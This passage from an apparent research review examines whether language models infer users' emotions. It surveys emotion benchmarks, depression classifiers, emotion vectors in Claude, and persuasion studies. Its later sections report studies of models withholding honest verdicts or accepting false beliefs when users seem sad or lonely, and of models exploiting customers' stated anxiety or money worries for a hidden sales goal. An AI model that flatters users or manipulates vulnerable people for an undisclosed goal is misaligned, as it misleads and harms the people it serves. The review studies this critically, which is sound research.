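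The posts also contain more than subtle cues. In one, the writer has won a film role and fears that the director will discover their lack of experience. The hidden word is "afraid", but the writer later says they are "scared". Even when no such word remains, the situation provides strong clues to the feeling. The 31% figure probably understates what current models can do, because OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, and larger models did better within every family that Shu and colleagues tested.

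### Exams about emotions and scenes by actors

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models, including versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, averaged 81% correct on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. ChatGPT also wrote new test questions, and people's scores on the new tests had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on the originals. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions and how people regulate them.

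Knowing how people usually feel in a given situation is different from being able to tell how a user feels. A typical test question might describe a woman whose employer cancels a project she has worked on for months, then ask what she is most likely to feel. The question supplies the relevant facts, and the test's makers have decided which answer is correct. Because the woman is fictional, nobody can check that answer against her own account of her feelings.

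*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a post about this research, describes the skills as understanding what causes emotions, how people express them and how people regulate them. A model with those skills should respond sensibly to the cover-letter writer who says they were laid off in March and are on their fortieth application. The skills wouldn't help it much with the two original messages, which describe no such events. The tested models are old by late 2026, but a newer model's higher score would have the same limitation.

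Scripted dialogue poses a similar problem. In *Emotion Recognition Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Diatlinko, Pavlov and colleagues (2026) tested small open-weight models, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, on transcripts of acted conversations. They measured performance by weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, weighted by how common the emotion is. The best score was 73.3% on dialogues by professional actors, with four emotions to choose from, and 60.3% on lines from the television series *Friends*, with seven. Systems trained specifically for the task did clearly better.

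In these datasets, the correct label is the emotion an actor was portraying or that annotators recognized. Sitcom writers also want the audience to understand each character within seconds, whereas someone asking a chatbot for help has no reason to make their mood obvious.

Performance was much lower in Russian, at 45.8%. Diatlinko and colleagues attribute this to a gap between languages. The low score may also reflect the recordings, in which actors expressed assigned emotions aloud. An actor can say a neutral sentence in an angry voice, and a model that receives only the transcript has no evidence of the anger.

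### The same call, scored four times

A measurement can be repeatable without being correct. LIWC, for example, finds the same number of pronouns in a text each time, but the count is a poor guide to how the writer feels. Language models can give different scores to the same text because they usually choose their words partly at random.

*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026), a study from the telecom company Orange, tested GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 15 anonymized customer-service calls in Polish, divided into 552 segments. Each model received the sound recording and an accurate transcript, and scored every segment four times on measures of the caller's state and the conversation.

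The researchers calculated each measure's reliability in the same sense as for the Serbian students' texts, but here the noise comes from differences between a model's runs on the same segment. They called a measure excellent if its reliability was at least 0.90.

Only 31 of the 213 measures (15%) were excellent in all three models, but a company that uses one model doesn't need to meet that strict requirement. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 46 excellent measures, GPT-4o audio had 88 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 126.

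Measures of emotion were less reliable than most of the others, averaging 0.50 in Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.45 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.78 in GPT-4o audio. Only three emotion measures were excellent in Gemini 2.0 Flash, so at most three of the 31 can be about emotion. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more consistent than 2.0 Flash on other measures, such as engagement, but slightly less consistent on emotion.

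Low reliability also limits accuracy. A single score with a reliability of 0.45 could correlate with callers' real feelings at no more than √0.45, or 0.67. Averaging several runs improves reliability, and with four runs, 89 measures had excellent reliability in all three models. This is practical for reviewing calls afterwards, but it adds delay and expense in a live conversation.

Even repeatable measures often differed between models. Only nine of the 31 had nearly identical values in all three comparisons between models. If one model consistently scores a caller as irritated and another consistently scores the same caller as calm, at least one of them is wrong. Krzemińska and colleagues didn't compare the scores with callers' own reports, so the study doesn't establish which scores were wrong.

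The results may not apply to text chats, because audio gives a model more information that it can interpret differently from one run to the next. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. The newer of the two Gemini versions tested was more consistent on some measures and less consistent on others, so a company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

### Classifiers for depression

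Researchers have tested text classifiers for depression more than for any passing mood, usually by comparing the results with a questionnaire or a diagnosis. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of this kind, excluding those that relied only on social media. The average accuracy was 80% across 43 studies (95% interval 76% to 83%), and the average AUC was 0.79 across 14 studies. By comparison, a pronoun count that has a correlation of 0.10 with depression has an AUC of about 0.56.

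Accuracy is a misleading measure when few people in the sample are depressed. Fisher and colleagues list a study of emails from cancer patients in which 127 of 4,070 patients were depressed. The classifier was right 92.5% of the time, but it found only 13% of the depressed patients, and its AUC was 0.54. A program that labeled every patient as not depressed would have been about 97% accurate.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging a classifier's accuracy on depressed people and its accuracy on everyone else. It averaged 71% across 16 studies. If a classifier got 71% of each group right and 10% of users were depressed, it would correctly flag 71 of every 1,000 users and wrongly flag 261, for a positive predictive value of 21%. The studies report an average positive predictive value of 78%, mainly because depressed people are much more common in many of their samples than among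 ordinary users.

Fisher and colleagues checked whether unpublished failures might have inflated the averages. They tested whether small studies tended to report better results and estimated how many studies were missing. Neither check found a problem with the accuracy figure. But these checks can't detect a bias that all the studies share, and there is probably one here. When a study tested several models, Fisher and colleagues used the best model's result, which will often have been partly due to luck.

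The studies also draw on a narrow range of data. More than half of the results in the wider review came from one collection of English interviews conducted by a virtual interviewer, or from its extended version. The original collection has 189 interviews. The averages count each dataset only once, but researchers have had years to adjust their methods to these interviews. *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection* (Ling and Chorney, 2026), for example, still uses them to test newer open models such as Gemma3 and Qwen3.

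Where the text comes from matters more than the type of classifier. Average accuracy was 84% for structured clinical interviews, 75% for answers to open-ended questions, and 70% for conversations with therapists, although only two studies contributed to the last figure. Fisher and colleagues suggest that direct questions about mood produce clearer signs of depression. If so, the classifiers depend heavily on people saying how they have been. Yet in one Spanish study, where 1,458 people answered the question "How do you feel today?", the classifier was right 53% of the time, slightly less often than if it had called nobody depressed.

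A smaller meta-analysis found stronger results. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, combined 15 models from 11 studies and found an average correlation of 0.605 between predictions and depression labels. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86. They too kept only the best model for each dataset. They tested whether small studies had inflated the result and found no sign of it, but such tests easily miss a bias with only 15 models.

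The two meta-analyses disagree about whether newer methods help. In Zhang and colleagues' data, models that represent words as series of numbers learned from large amounts of text scored 0.741, compared with 0.514 for models based on traditional features such as word counts. In Fisher and colleagues' data, methods based on lists of psychologically relevant words had the highest average accuracy, at 86%, but only five studies used them. Each group included so few studies that differences in the type of text or the sample could explain either result.

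Most of these classifiers are older and simpler than today's chatbots. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* covers the models that underlie chatbots and combines results for depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk. GPT-4 identified 83% of people with a condition and correctly cleared 77% of those without one. The interval for the 83% figure runs from 38% to 97%, so it is very weak evidence of how GPT-4 would do in a new setting, and even weaker evidence of how its successors would. The studies also differed in what they counted as correct, and one used written case descriptions instead of patients' own words.

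### Do language models use function words to infer feelings?

A model might achieve all these results without using pronouns or other function words. Researchers can test this by removing some of the words and seeing what the model can still do.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested small Llama and Gemma models on short passages that convey an emotion through events, without naming it. It trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. The probes separated emotional from neutral passages perfectly in all six models. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a follow-up that provides a larger set of passages, reports that accuracy at identifying which of eight emotions a passage conveyed was only 1% to 7% lower for passages without emotion words than for passages with them.

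So these models don't need words like "sad" to detect that a text is emotional. However, the passages still contained all their other content words. A story about an empty chair at a family dinner conveys grief through the chair and the dinner, and a model could recognize it without using the pronouns. The experiment is therefore good evidence about described feelings, but it provides almost no evidence about feelings that show only in style. The original set was also small, with four passages for each combination of conditions.

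Other experiments show that models do learn from function words, but to judge grammar rather than feelings. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) deleted function words from sentences and tested whether models could identify the grammatical ones. Accuracy fell most for models trained on ordinary English. This suggests that those models had come to rely on function words, which carry much of English grammar.

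The closest evidence about style comes from research on authorship. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate models on the writing of eight authors. In one version of the texts, the same placeholder replaced every content word, leaving only function words. The models still learned author-specific patterns for five of the eight. When the texts kept their content words and lost their function words instead, the number was six. A language model can therefore learn a person's habits from function words alone, at least with a large body of text from each person. These habits are much more stable than a mood, so this doesn't show that a model could infer how someone felt on a particular day.

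None of these researchers changed only a writer's pronouns and then asked a model how the writer felt. A researcher could easily do this by replacing "what I should take out" with "what should come out" in the second cover-letter message, then comparing the model's estimates of stress over many such pairs. A second version of the experiment could keep the function words and replace content words such as "letter" and "Friday" with placeholders.

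If changing only the function words in a message changed a model's estimate of stress, the model would be using those words, but it wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Pronouns are such weak evidence in a short message that one extra "I" should barely change an accurate model's estimate. A large change would mean the model had learned to treat a weak average tendency as a strong sign of stress.

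## What does a model represent about its user's feelings, and how do its replies change?

Language models have internal representations of emotions, including the user's. They tend to criticize users less when a prompt describes them as lonely or distressed. Almost all of the evidence for this concerns feelings that someone stated or that follow from the events described. It doesn't establish that replies change when only the style of a message suggests a feeling.

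### How researchers find an emotion inside a model

A model's activations are the numbers it calculates as it processes each piece of a text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Anthropic team listed 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one. The team banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one "nervous" story, an athlete with sweaty palms waits outside a coach's office.

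The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one, leaving out the opening words, where the emotion might not be clear yet. The vector for an emotion e is

v_e = a_e − ā,

where a_e is the average activation for the stories about that emotion and ā is the average over all 171 emotions. Subtracting ā removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The team also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues. To test a new text, they measured how closely the model's activations lined up with each vector. The closer the match, the more active the vector.

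An emotion vector can become active because a user's situation is dangerous, so its activity does not measure the user's mood. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed one digit of the dose, raising it from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user was just as cheerful.

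The researchers also compared users who said they felt an emotion with users who said they did not. The emotion's vector was similarly active for both early in processing, but later dropped to near zero for the negated version. So the model uses the literal meaning of at least one function word, "not", in representing feelings, which is different from treating frequent negations as a sign of stress.

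### The user's feeling and the tone of the reply

A calm reply to a frightened user involves two emotions, the user's and the one the reply expresses. To separate them, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages where the two should differ. In one, the user has just lost a job after 15 years. In another, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The team measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and at the colon just before the reply.

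Values at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those just before the reply. Values in the reply itself correlated more strongly with those just before it (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59). The last activations before a reply therefore mostly reflect the tone of what the model is about to write. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector was more active just before the reply than at the end of the user's message, even when the user had complained that the previous answer was a waste of time.

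The researchers used only eight messages and chose them because a suitable reply would differ in tone from the message. The correlation of 0.11 would probably be higher in ordinary conversation, where good news tends to get a cheerful answer.

The model also represents the two speakers' emotions separately. To show this, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a random emotion for each speaker. They then derived one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The two sets were almost unrelated. The researchers found much the same vectors when they relabeled the speakers as generic characters, so neither set was specific to the user or the assistant.

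Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activations while it writes. In this experiment, the user sent only a greeting. When the team added the vector for a nervous present speaker, the model wrote that it didn't know whether to say anything. With the vector for a nervous other speaker, it told the user not to worry and offered help, and with the vector for an angry other speaker, it apologized. The greeting contained no emotion, so the vectors must have caused these changes. Some other steered replies were nonsense, including one that welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership.

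### The search for a lasting record of mood

A model could represent a speaker's mood continuously throughout a conversation, even while the speaker talks about something else. To test for this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated scenes that each began by stating how a character felt. They then trained a probe on the model's activations during the character's later words to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

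| What the character did with the emotion | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed it naturally | 71% |
| Hid it behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Wrote a story featuring another emotion | 76% |
| Discussed someone else's emotion | 83% |

The 76% for hidden emotions comes from a probe that tested whether a stated feeling left a trace in the model's later activations. In one scene, the model first reads in the preamble that Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion. Cameron then calmly tells a coworker that the winner will do well. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can tell what a person is hiding from how they write.

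The drop to 39% on neutral topics may come partly from how the researchers made the scenes. For that condition, they added new preambles to ordinary dialogues, so the wording of the dialogues could not reveal the emotion. In the other conditions, a model wrote the character's words from instructions that specified the emotion, so those words could contain patterns that revealed it.

Sofroniew and colleagues suspected that their probe had overfitted to quirks of the generated scenes. On a large collection of ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages it responded to most had little recognizable emotional content. The accuracy figures can't rule out overfitting, because the test scenes came from the same generated datasets as the training scenes.

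The emotion vectors from the stories don't provide a lasting record either. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the study for general readers, calls them "local" because they mainly reflect the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words. While the model writes a story, for example, they follow the character's emotions. A model may not need a lasting record, since its attention mechanism can retrieve information from any earlier part of the conversation when needed. The researchers also say a lasting record might exist in a form their simple probes can't detect.

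The researchers did find "emotion deflection" vectors, which become active when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express. When they steered the model with the sadness deflection vector, it wrote a reply in which a character whose grandmother had just died said he was fine. This is the study's closest evidence that a model can recognize a false "I'm fine", but the vectors depend on context that makes the hidden emotion likely, which a user who writes only "I'm fine, just busy" doesn't provide.

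### Dashboards and trackers

Chatbot users normally can't see how the chatbot represents them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented TalkTuner, an early attempt to show them. The interface displayed the chatbot's internal model of the user's age, gender and education beside the conversation, and one version let users change it. In the user study, the accuracy of this internal model rose steadily over the conversation for men but improved little for women, whose gender and education the system often misclassified.

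Those attributes did not include feelings, which would be harder to display because a person's mood is more likely than their education to change during a chat. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting record of mood that a dashboard could show.

A system can instead keep an explicit estimate of the user's state. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes a version of MetaMind, which uses three agents. The first forms hypotheses about the user's mental state from the conversation and revises them at each turn. The second checks them against social norms and safety constraints, and the third writes the reply.

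Schuchert and Holz's *Aura* (2026) uses a webcam instead of text to estimate from facial expressions whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. If the evidence persists, the system can change the style of a reply midway, for instance by giving a confused user an example or a bored one a summary. In a 20-person study, participants reported larger gains in understanding with Aura than with an ordinary Llama 3 model, and spent 21% less time interacting with it than with existing models. The comparison models never changed style midway, so it is unclear whether the emotion estimates helped or whether examples and summaries would have helped regardless of the user's mood.

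To produce training data for *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose moods, beliefs and goals changed during a conversation, and gave an "Oracle" assistant direct access to those states while it wrote its replies. They then trained ordinary models on the conversations and the Oracle's replies, without the hidden states. This is meant to teach a model to respond as if it knew things that the user only hints at.

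This training raised the models' scores for following users' preferences by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points on one test. Two of the three models also improved at reasoning about people's beliefs, while the third had mixed results. The main tests covered preferences, beliefs and actions rather than feelings. A language model generated the simulated users' hints, and real people may reveal their moods differently.

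### One verdict for a stranger, another for the user

If a model changes only its tone for a sad user, the user still gets the same advice. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether the verdict changes too. (Jiayi Li also led the 2025 study in which strangers and models labeled the emotions in other people's posts.)

The researchers took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They first asked seven models to comment on "the narrator's actions", as though a third party had written the post. They used five wordings of this request and kept the majority verdict. They then sent each model the same post with no instructions, as though the user had written it. GPT-4.1 labeled whether each response implied that the poster had acted wrongly, and its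 labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

One poster had served on a jury, recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors toward a conviction. A model evaluating the poster as a narrator described this as highly unethical and potentially illegal. When it addressed the poster as the user, it wrote that the experience must have been surprising and that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When it also had information that the user had been feeling sad, it wrote that feeling some satisfaction was understandable.

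Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical judgments when it addressed the user, the lowest rate of the seven models. Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%, the highest rate, and GPT-5 withheld 40.6%. The models rarely became more critical. GPT-5 did so in 3.5% of the cases where it had judged the narrator not to be at fault.

Part of this gap may come from the instructions, since only the first request asked for an evaluation. A reply that assigned no blame counted as "not wrong", so a model that offered sympathy because nobody had asked it for a verdict would appear to have withheld one.

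### What changes when the model has information about a mood

Li and colleagues' next comparison avoids that problem because the model addressed the user in both conditions. The conditions differed in affective context, meaning information about the user's feelings, which the researchers supplied in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). This context described the user as having recently felt one of seven ways, such as sad, lonely or optimistic.

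On average, loneliness raised the share of withheld judgments by a further 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the mood. Li and colleagues suggest that emotional context acts as a signal of vulnerability, which fits loneliness and distress better than joy. Since joy also raised the share, much of the effect may come from mentioning any mood at all, with unpleasant moods adding a smaller amount.

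How a model learns the user's mood can also matter. Claude was among the models that changed least when the system prompt described the mood. But when the user had mentioned feeling distressed in an earlier message, the share of judgments Claude withheld rose by 16 percentage points.

Li and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment with 400 opinions from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, another Reddit forum. Models rarely switched from disagreeing to agreeing. They more often stopped taking a position, which the researchers call evasive sycophancy. Some replies restated the opinion and called the issue complex, and others turned to the user's feelings. Among opinions that GPT-4o had disagreed with, the share that got a noncommittal reply rose by 57.9 percentage points when the user was distressed. This figure comes from only about 38 posts, because GPT-4o had disagreed with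 fewer than 10% of the opinions.

In all these tests, the researchers told the model how the user felt. They note that they did not test other ways of learning about a mood, including linguistic markers. A sentence such as "the user has been feeling lonely lately" is much clearer than a few extra pronouns, so the results don't show that the second cover-letter message would get a softer reply than the first.

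An assistant with a memory could blur this distinction. If it inferred from someone's style that they were lonely and saved that guess as a note, later conversations would include much the same sentence that Li and colleagues put in their prompts. Unless the note recorded where the guess came from, the model would have no indication of how weak the evidence was.

### Warmth training and factual errors

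Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier manner leads models to make more factual errors. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) compared models trained to be warm with the originals on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. A page about the study gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling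 coughing "an interesting response".

When the user added a sentence expressing sadness, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness made no reliable difference. Warm models were also more likely to accept a user's false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. When questions included false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'.

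As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone doesn't explain the errors. Instructing ordinary models to be warm had effects similar to those of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

The figure for sadness compares warm models with their originals, so it doesn't show how much sadness affects an ordinary model. Commercial developers may also use more careful training methods than the one in this study. The users stated their feelings, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

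### When is softening good care?

There is a reasonable case for softening criticism. A person in distress may be unable to take it in, and a good friend might wait until the next day to give it. The model's verdict on a stranger may also be too harsh. Claude judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 94% of the Reddit posts and Qwen 2.5 did in 58%, so at least one of them misjudged many posts. Li and colleagues show that models are inconsistent, but not that the softer reply is worse.

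This defense doesn't apply to Ibrahim and colleagues' results, because sadness doesn't change which medical answer is correct. It also doesn't apply to a reply that leaves out something the user needs in order to decide what to do. The juror, for example, may have helped convict someone unfairly, and a court might still be able to act if the juror came forward.

A tactful reply can open with sympathy and use gentle words, but it should still make the model's assessment clear to the user. Researchers can test this by scoring tone and verdict separately, as Li and colleagues did. In their study, affective context made replies more empathetic for all seven moods in all seven models. Replies that disagreed with the user were often empathetic too, so a model doesn't have to drop its verdict to sound kind. But replies that took no position were the most empathetic.

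Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments suggest why warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was afraid to paint them. Claude's normal reply explained why coincidences are easy to notice and suggested a way to test the belief, but also said that the fear was real and worth addressing. With more of the "loving" vector, Claude told the user not to fear their "gift". The normal reply shows that one answer can contain both sympathy and disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, though nobody yet knows whether this would keep models both warm and honest.

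A follow-up question would help show whether a model is delaying its judgment or withholding it. After a gentle first reply, the user could ask, "So was I wrong?" If the model delayed its judgment out of tact, it should then give the same verdict it gave about a stranger, in whatever tone suits the user. If it still avoids the question or reverses its verdict without new information, it is withholding its judgment. Li and colleagues scored only one reply to each post, so they couldn't make this distinction.

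A model sometimes has to make a judgment from a single message. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' eight messages, a user had been having sharp chest pains for weeks but was sure they were nothing to worry about. Claude thanked the user for sharing this and, in the same sentence, said it needed to be direct.

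## Does inferring feelings make a model better at persuasion or manipulation?

Knowing how a user feels may help a model persuade them a little, but nobody appears to have tested this properly for moods inferred from text. There is much better evidence that many models given a sales goal by a company will exploit a feeling the user has stated.

Persuasion means changing someone's mind through any kind of communication. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits the person's judgment, for instance by taking advantage of a vulnerable mood. Telling an anxious traveler to take a voucher so that they can stop worrying is manipulation, whereas telling them that a refund is worth more than the voucher is ordinary persuasion.

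The fear is that a model could infer a user's feeling, choose a message to suit it, change what the user does, and learn from the result what to try next time. Models can already infer many feelings that people state or describe, but there is little evidence that they can infer feelings from style alone. This offers only limited reassurance, because upset users may simply say that they are upset.

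### Stated anxiety and a hidden sales goal

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether models tailor their message to a customer's situation. They assembled 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. They first recorded which option each of 15 models recommended when it had no sales goal. They then made the other option the company's goal in the system prompt, which customers can't see.

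Each customer message had one version in which the customer felt too anxious to think straight and another in which they felt calm and could take their time. Another pair of versions compared customers who were short of money with customers who weren't. Two language models judged whether each reply used the customer's situation as a reason to take the company's option, or to pressure them to decide at once or stop asking other people. When the two models agreed, their labels closely matched those of human annotators.

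A pushy model may exploit what calm customers say too, so the researchers calculated

targeting = (E_anxious, goal − E_anxious, no goal) − (E_calm, goal − E_calm, no goal),

where E is the share of replies that exploit the customer's situation. In the nine open-source models, targeting of anxious customers was 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 8.2), and targeting of customers short of money was 10.4 points. In another version, the prompt promised the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. The figures then rose to 11.6 and 15.8.

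The models also matched their tactics to the problem. About 70% of the sentences that exploited anxiety offered emotional relief, while most that exploited money worries presented the cost as a saving or an investment.

Some models behaved much better. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini did pursue the goal, but it exploited customers short of money less than customers with plenty (targeting of -6.7 points). It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. The open-source models stopped targeting anxious customers when the prompt told them to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, but they still targeted customers short of money.

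The customers in this study were fictional, so it doesn't show whether such replies would work on real people. The customers also stated their feelings outright. A customer who showed them only through a subtle cue, such as writing "I" more often, might get the same reply as everyone else.

### Does personal information make a message more persuasive?

Most research on tailored messages concerns lasting traits or facts such as age and politics, not moods. Its results seem to conflict. Two well-known studies reported that using personal information made messages more persuasive, while two larger ones found little benefit.

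In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3 write messages for particular kinds of people. For example, they asked for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants rated the messages and filled in questionnaires about their personality, values or politics, so the researchers could test whether they preferred messages written for people like them.

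Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged ten-minute debates between participants and either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants would move toward their opponent's view were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a person without it. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time (1.812 / 2.812).

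That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a calculation error, which they reported in *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected result is not significant (p = 0.07), and they now say the comparison can't establish that personal information gave GPT-4 an extra advantage.

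In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), Americans read a 200-word message from GPT-4 about one of four political issues. Some messages were generic, some used up to nine facts about the reader, and some used facts that were wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Some models had information about the person's existing opinion and their reasons for it, or about their background.

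| Study | Participants | Tailored messages compared with | Gain from personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | Mostly messages for other kinds of people | 20 of 33 effects significant |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | 900 | GPT-4 without the information | Odds 48.7% higher (-2.9% to 127.6%) |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Generic GPT-4 messages | -1.4 points, not significant |
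| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Conversations without the information | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |

After the correction, the studies disagree less than they first appeared to. Salvi and colleagues' interval ranges from a slight decrease in the odds to more than double, so it is compatible with the small gain in the largest study. Only Matz and colleagues' results still look clearly more favorable to tailoring.

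One likely reason is that their participants mostly rated how persuasive they found an ad, and such ratings are easier to change than an opinion or a purchase. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings and found that people considered real political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) studied attitude change and found that customized messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

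The measured effect of tailoring also depends on the comparison message. An introvert may prefer an ad about quiet evenings to one about parties mainly because the party ad puts them off. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and only their last study compared tailored ads with generic ones. In that study, people who saw an ad for a weekend in Rome that ChatGPT had tailored to their personality said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic ad. Tailored sneaker ads made no reliable difference. Tailoring may help more with a trip to Rome, which has many attractions to choose from, than with a political position, for which the best argument may be much the same for everyone.

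Tailoring a message to wrong facts about the reader can make it less persuasive than a generic one. In Hackenburg and Margetts' study, messages based on wrong facts moved opinions by 3.12 percentage points, compared with 4.83 for messages based on correct facts and 6.20 for generic messages. If the same is true of moods, a persuader who guesses someone's mood from a few pronouns could do worse than one who ignores it, because many of the guesses will be wrong.

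None of the four studies tailored its messages to a current mood. Matz and colleagues even left out neuroticism, one of the traits most closely linked to I-talk, because they expected messages written for emotionally stable people to appeal to everyone. Mood might matter more than personality, since it affects how people think when they make a decision, but these results can't show whether it does. Hackenburg and Margetts wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they don't rule out AI enhancing personalized persuasion.

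### What changes minds without knowing the mood

Models can be very persuasive without knowing anything about the person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it only to be as persuasive as it could, about five times the gain from personalization. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and listening, are closer to reading people, but both did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

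*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of expert persuaders that included four world debating champions. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) offers one possible explanation of how a model could persuade people without understanding them well. People may respond to appeals to emotion or authority even if the persuader has no accurate idea of what they think.

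*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that favored one side. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, and in about half of them it also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

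In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, compared with 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet both versions changed people's beliefs about equally, and more than the cards did. In the investment experiments, the instructions to manipulate strengthened some people's existing preferences but didn't lead more people to change sides or invest their bonus. The model was least effective on health, where the version with only a goal strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did.

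Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behavior. This seems to suggest that emotional manipulation is ineffective, but the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Emotional framing and appeals to authority had the strongest effects, and some of these were still present a week later. It is therefore too early to conclude that emotional appeals don't work.

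A hidden goal may matter more than any tactic. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025), 233 people got advice from an AI about purchases or about emotional matters such as resolving a conflict. Advisers with only a hidden goal could sway people as effectively as advisers that also used established psychological tactics. According to Jiang and colleagues' ] summary of that study, the hidden goals made the odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times as high, yet participants rated the advisers as helpful.

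### The missing experiment on mood

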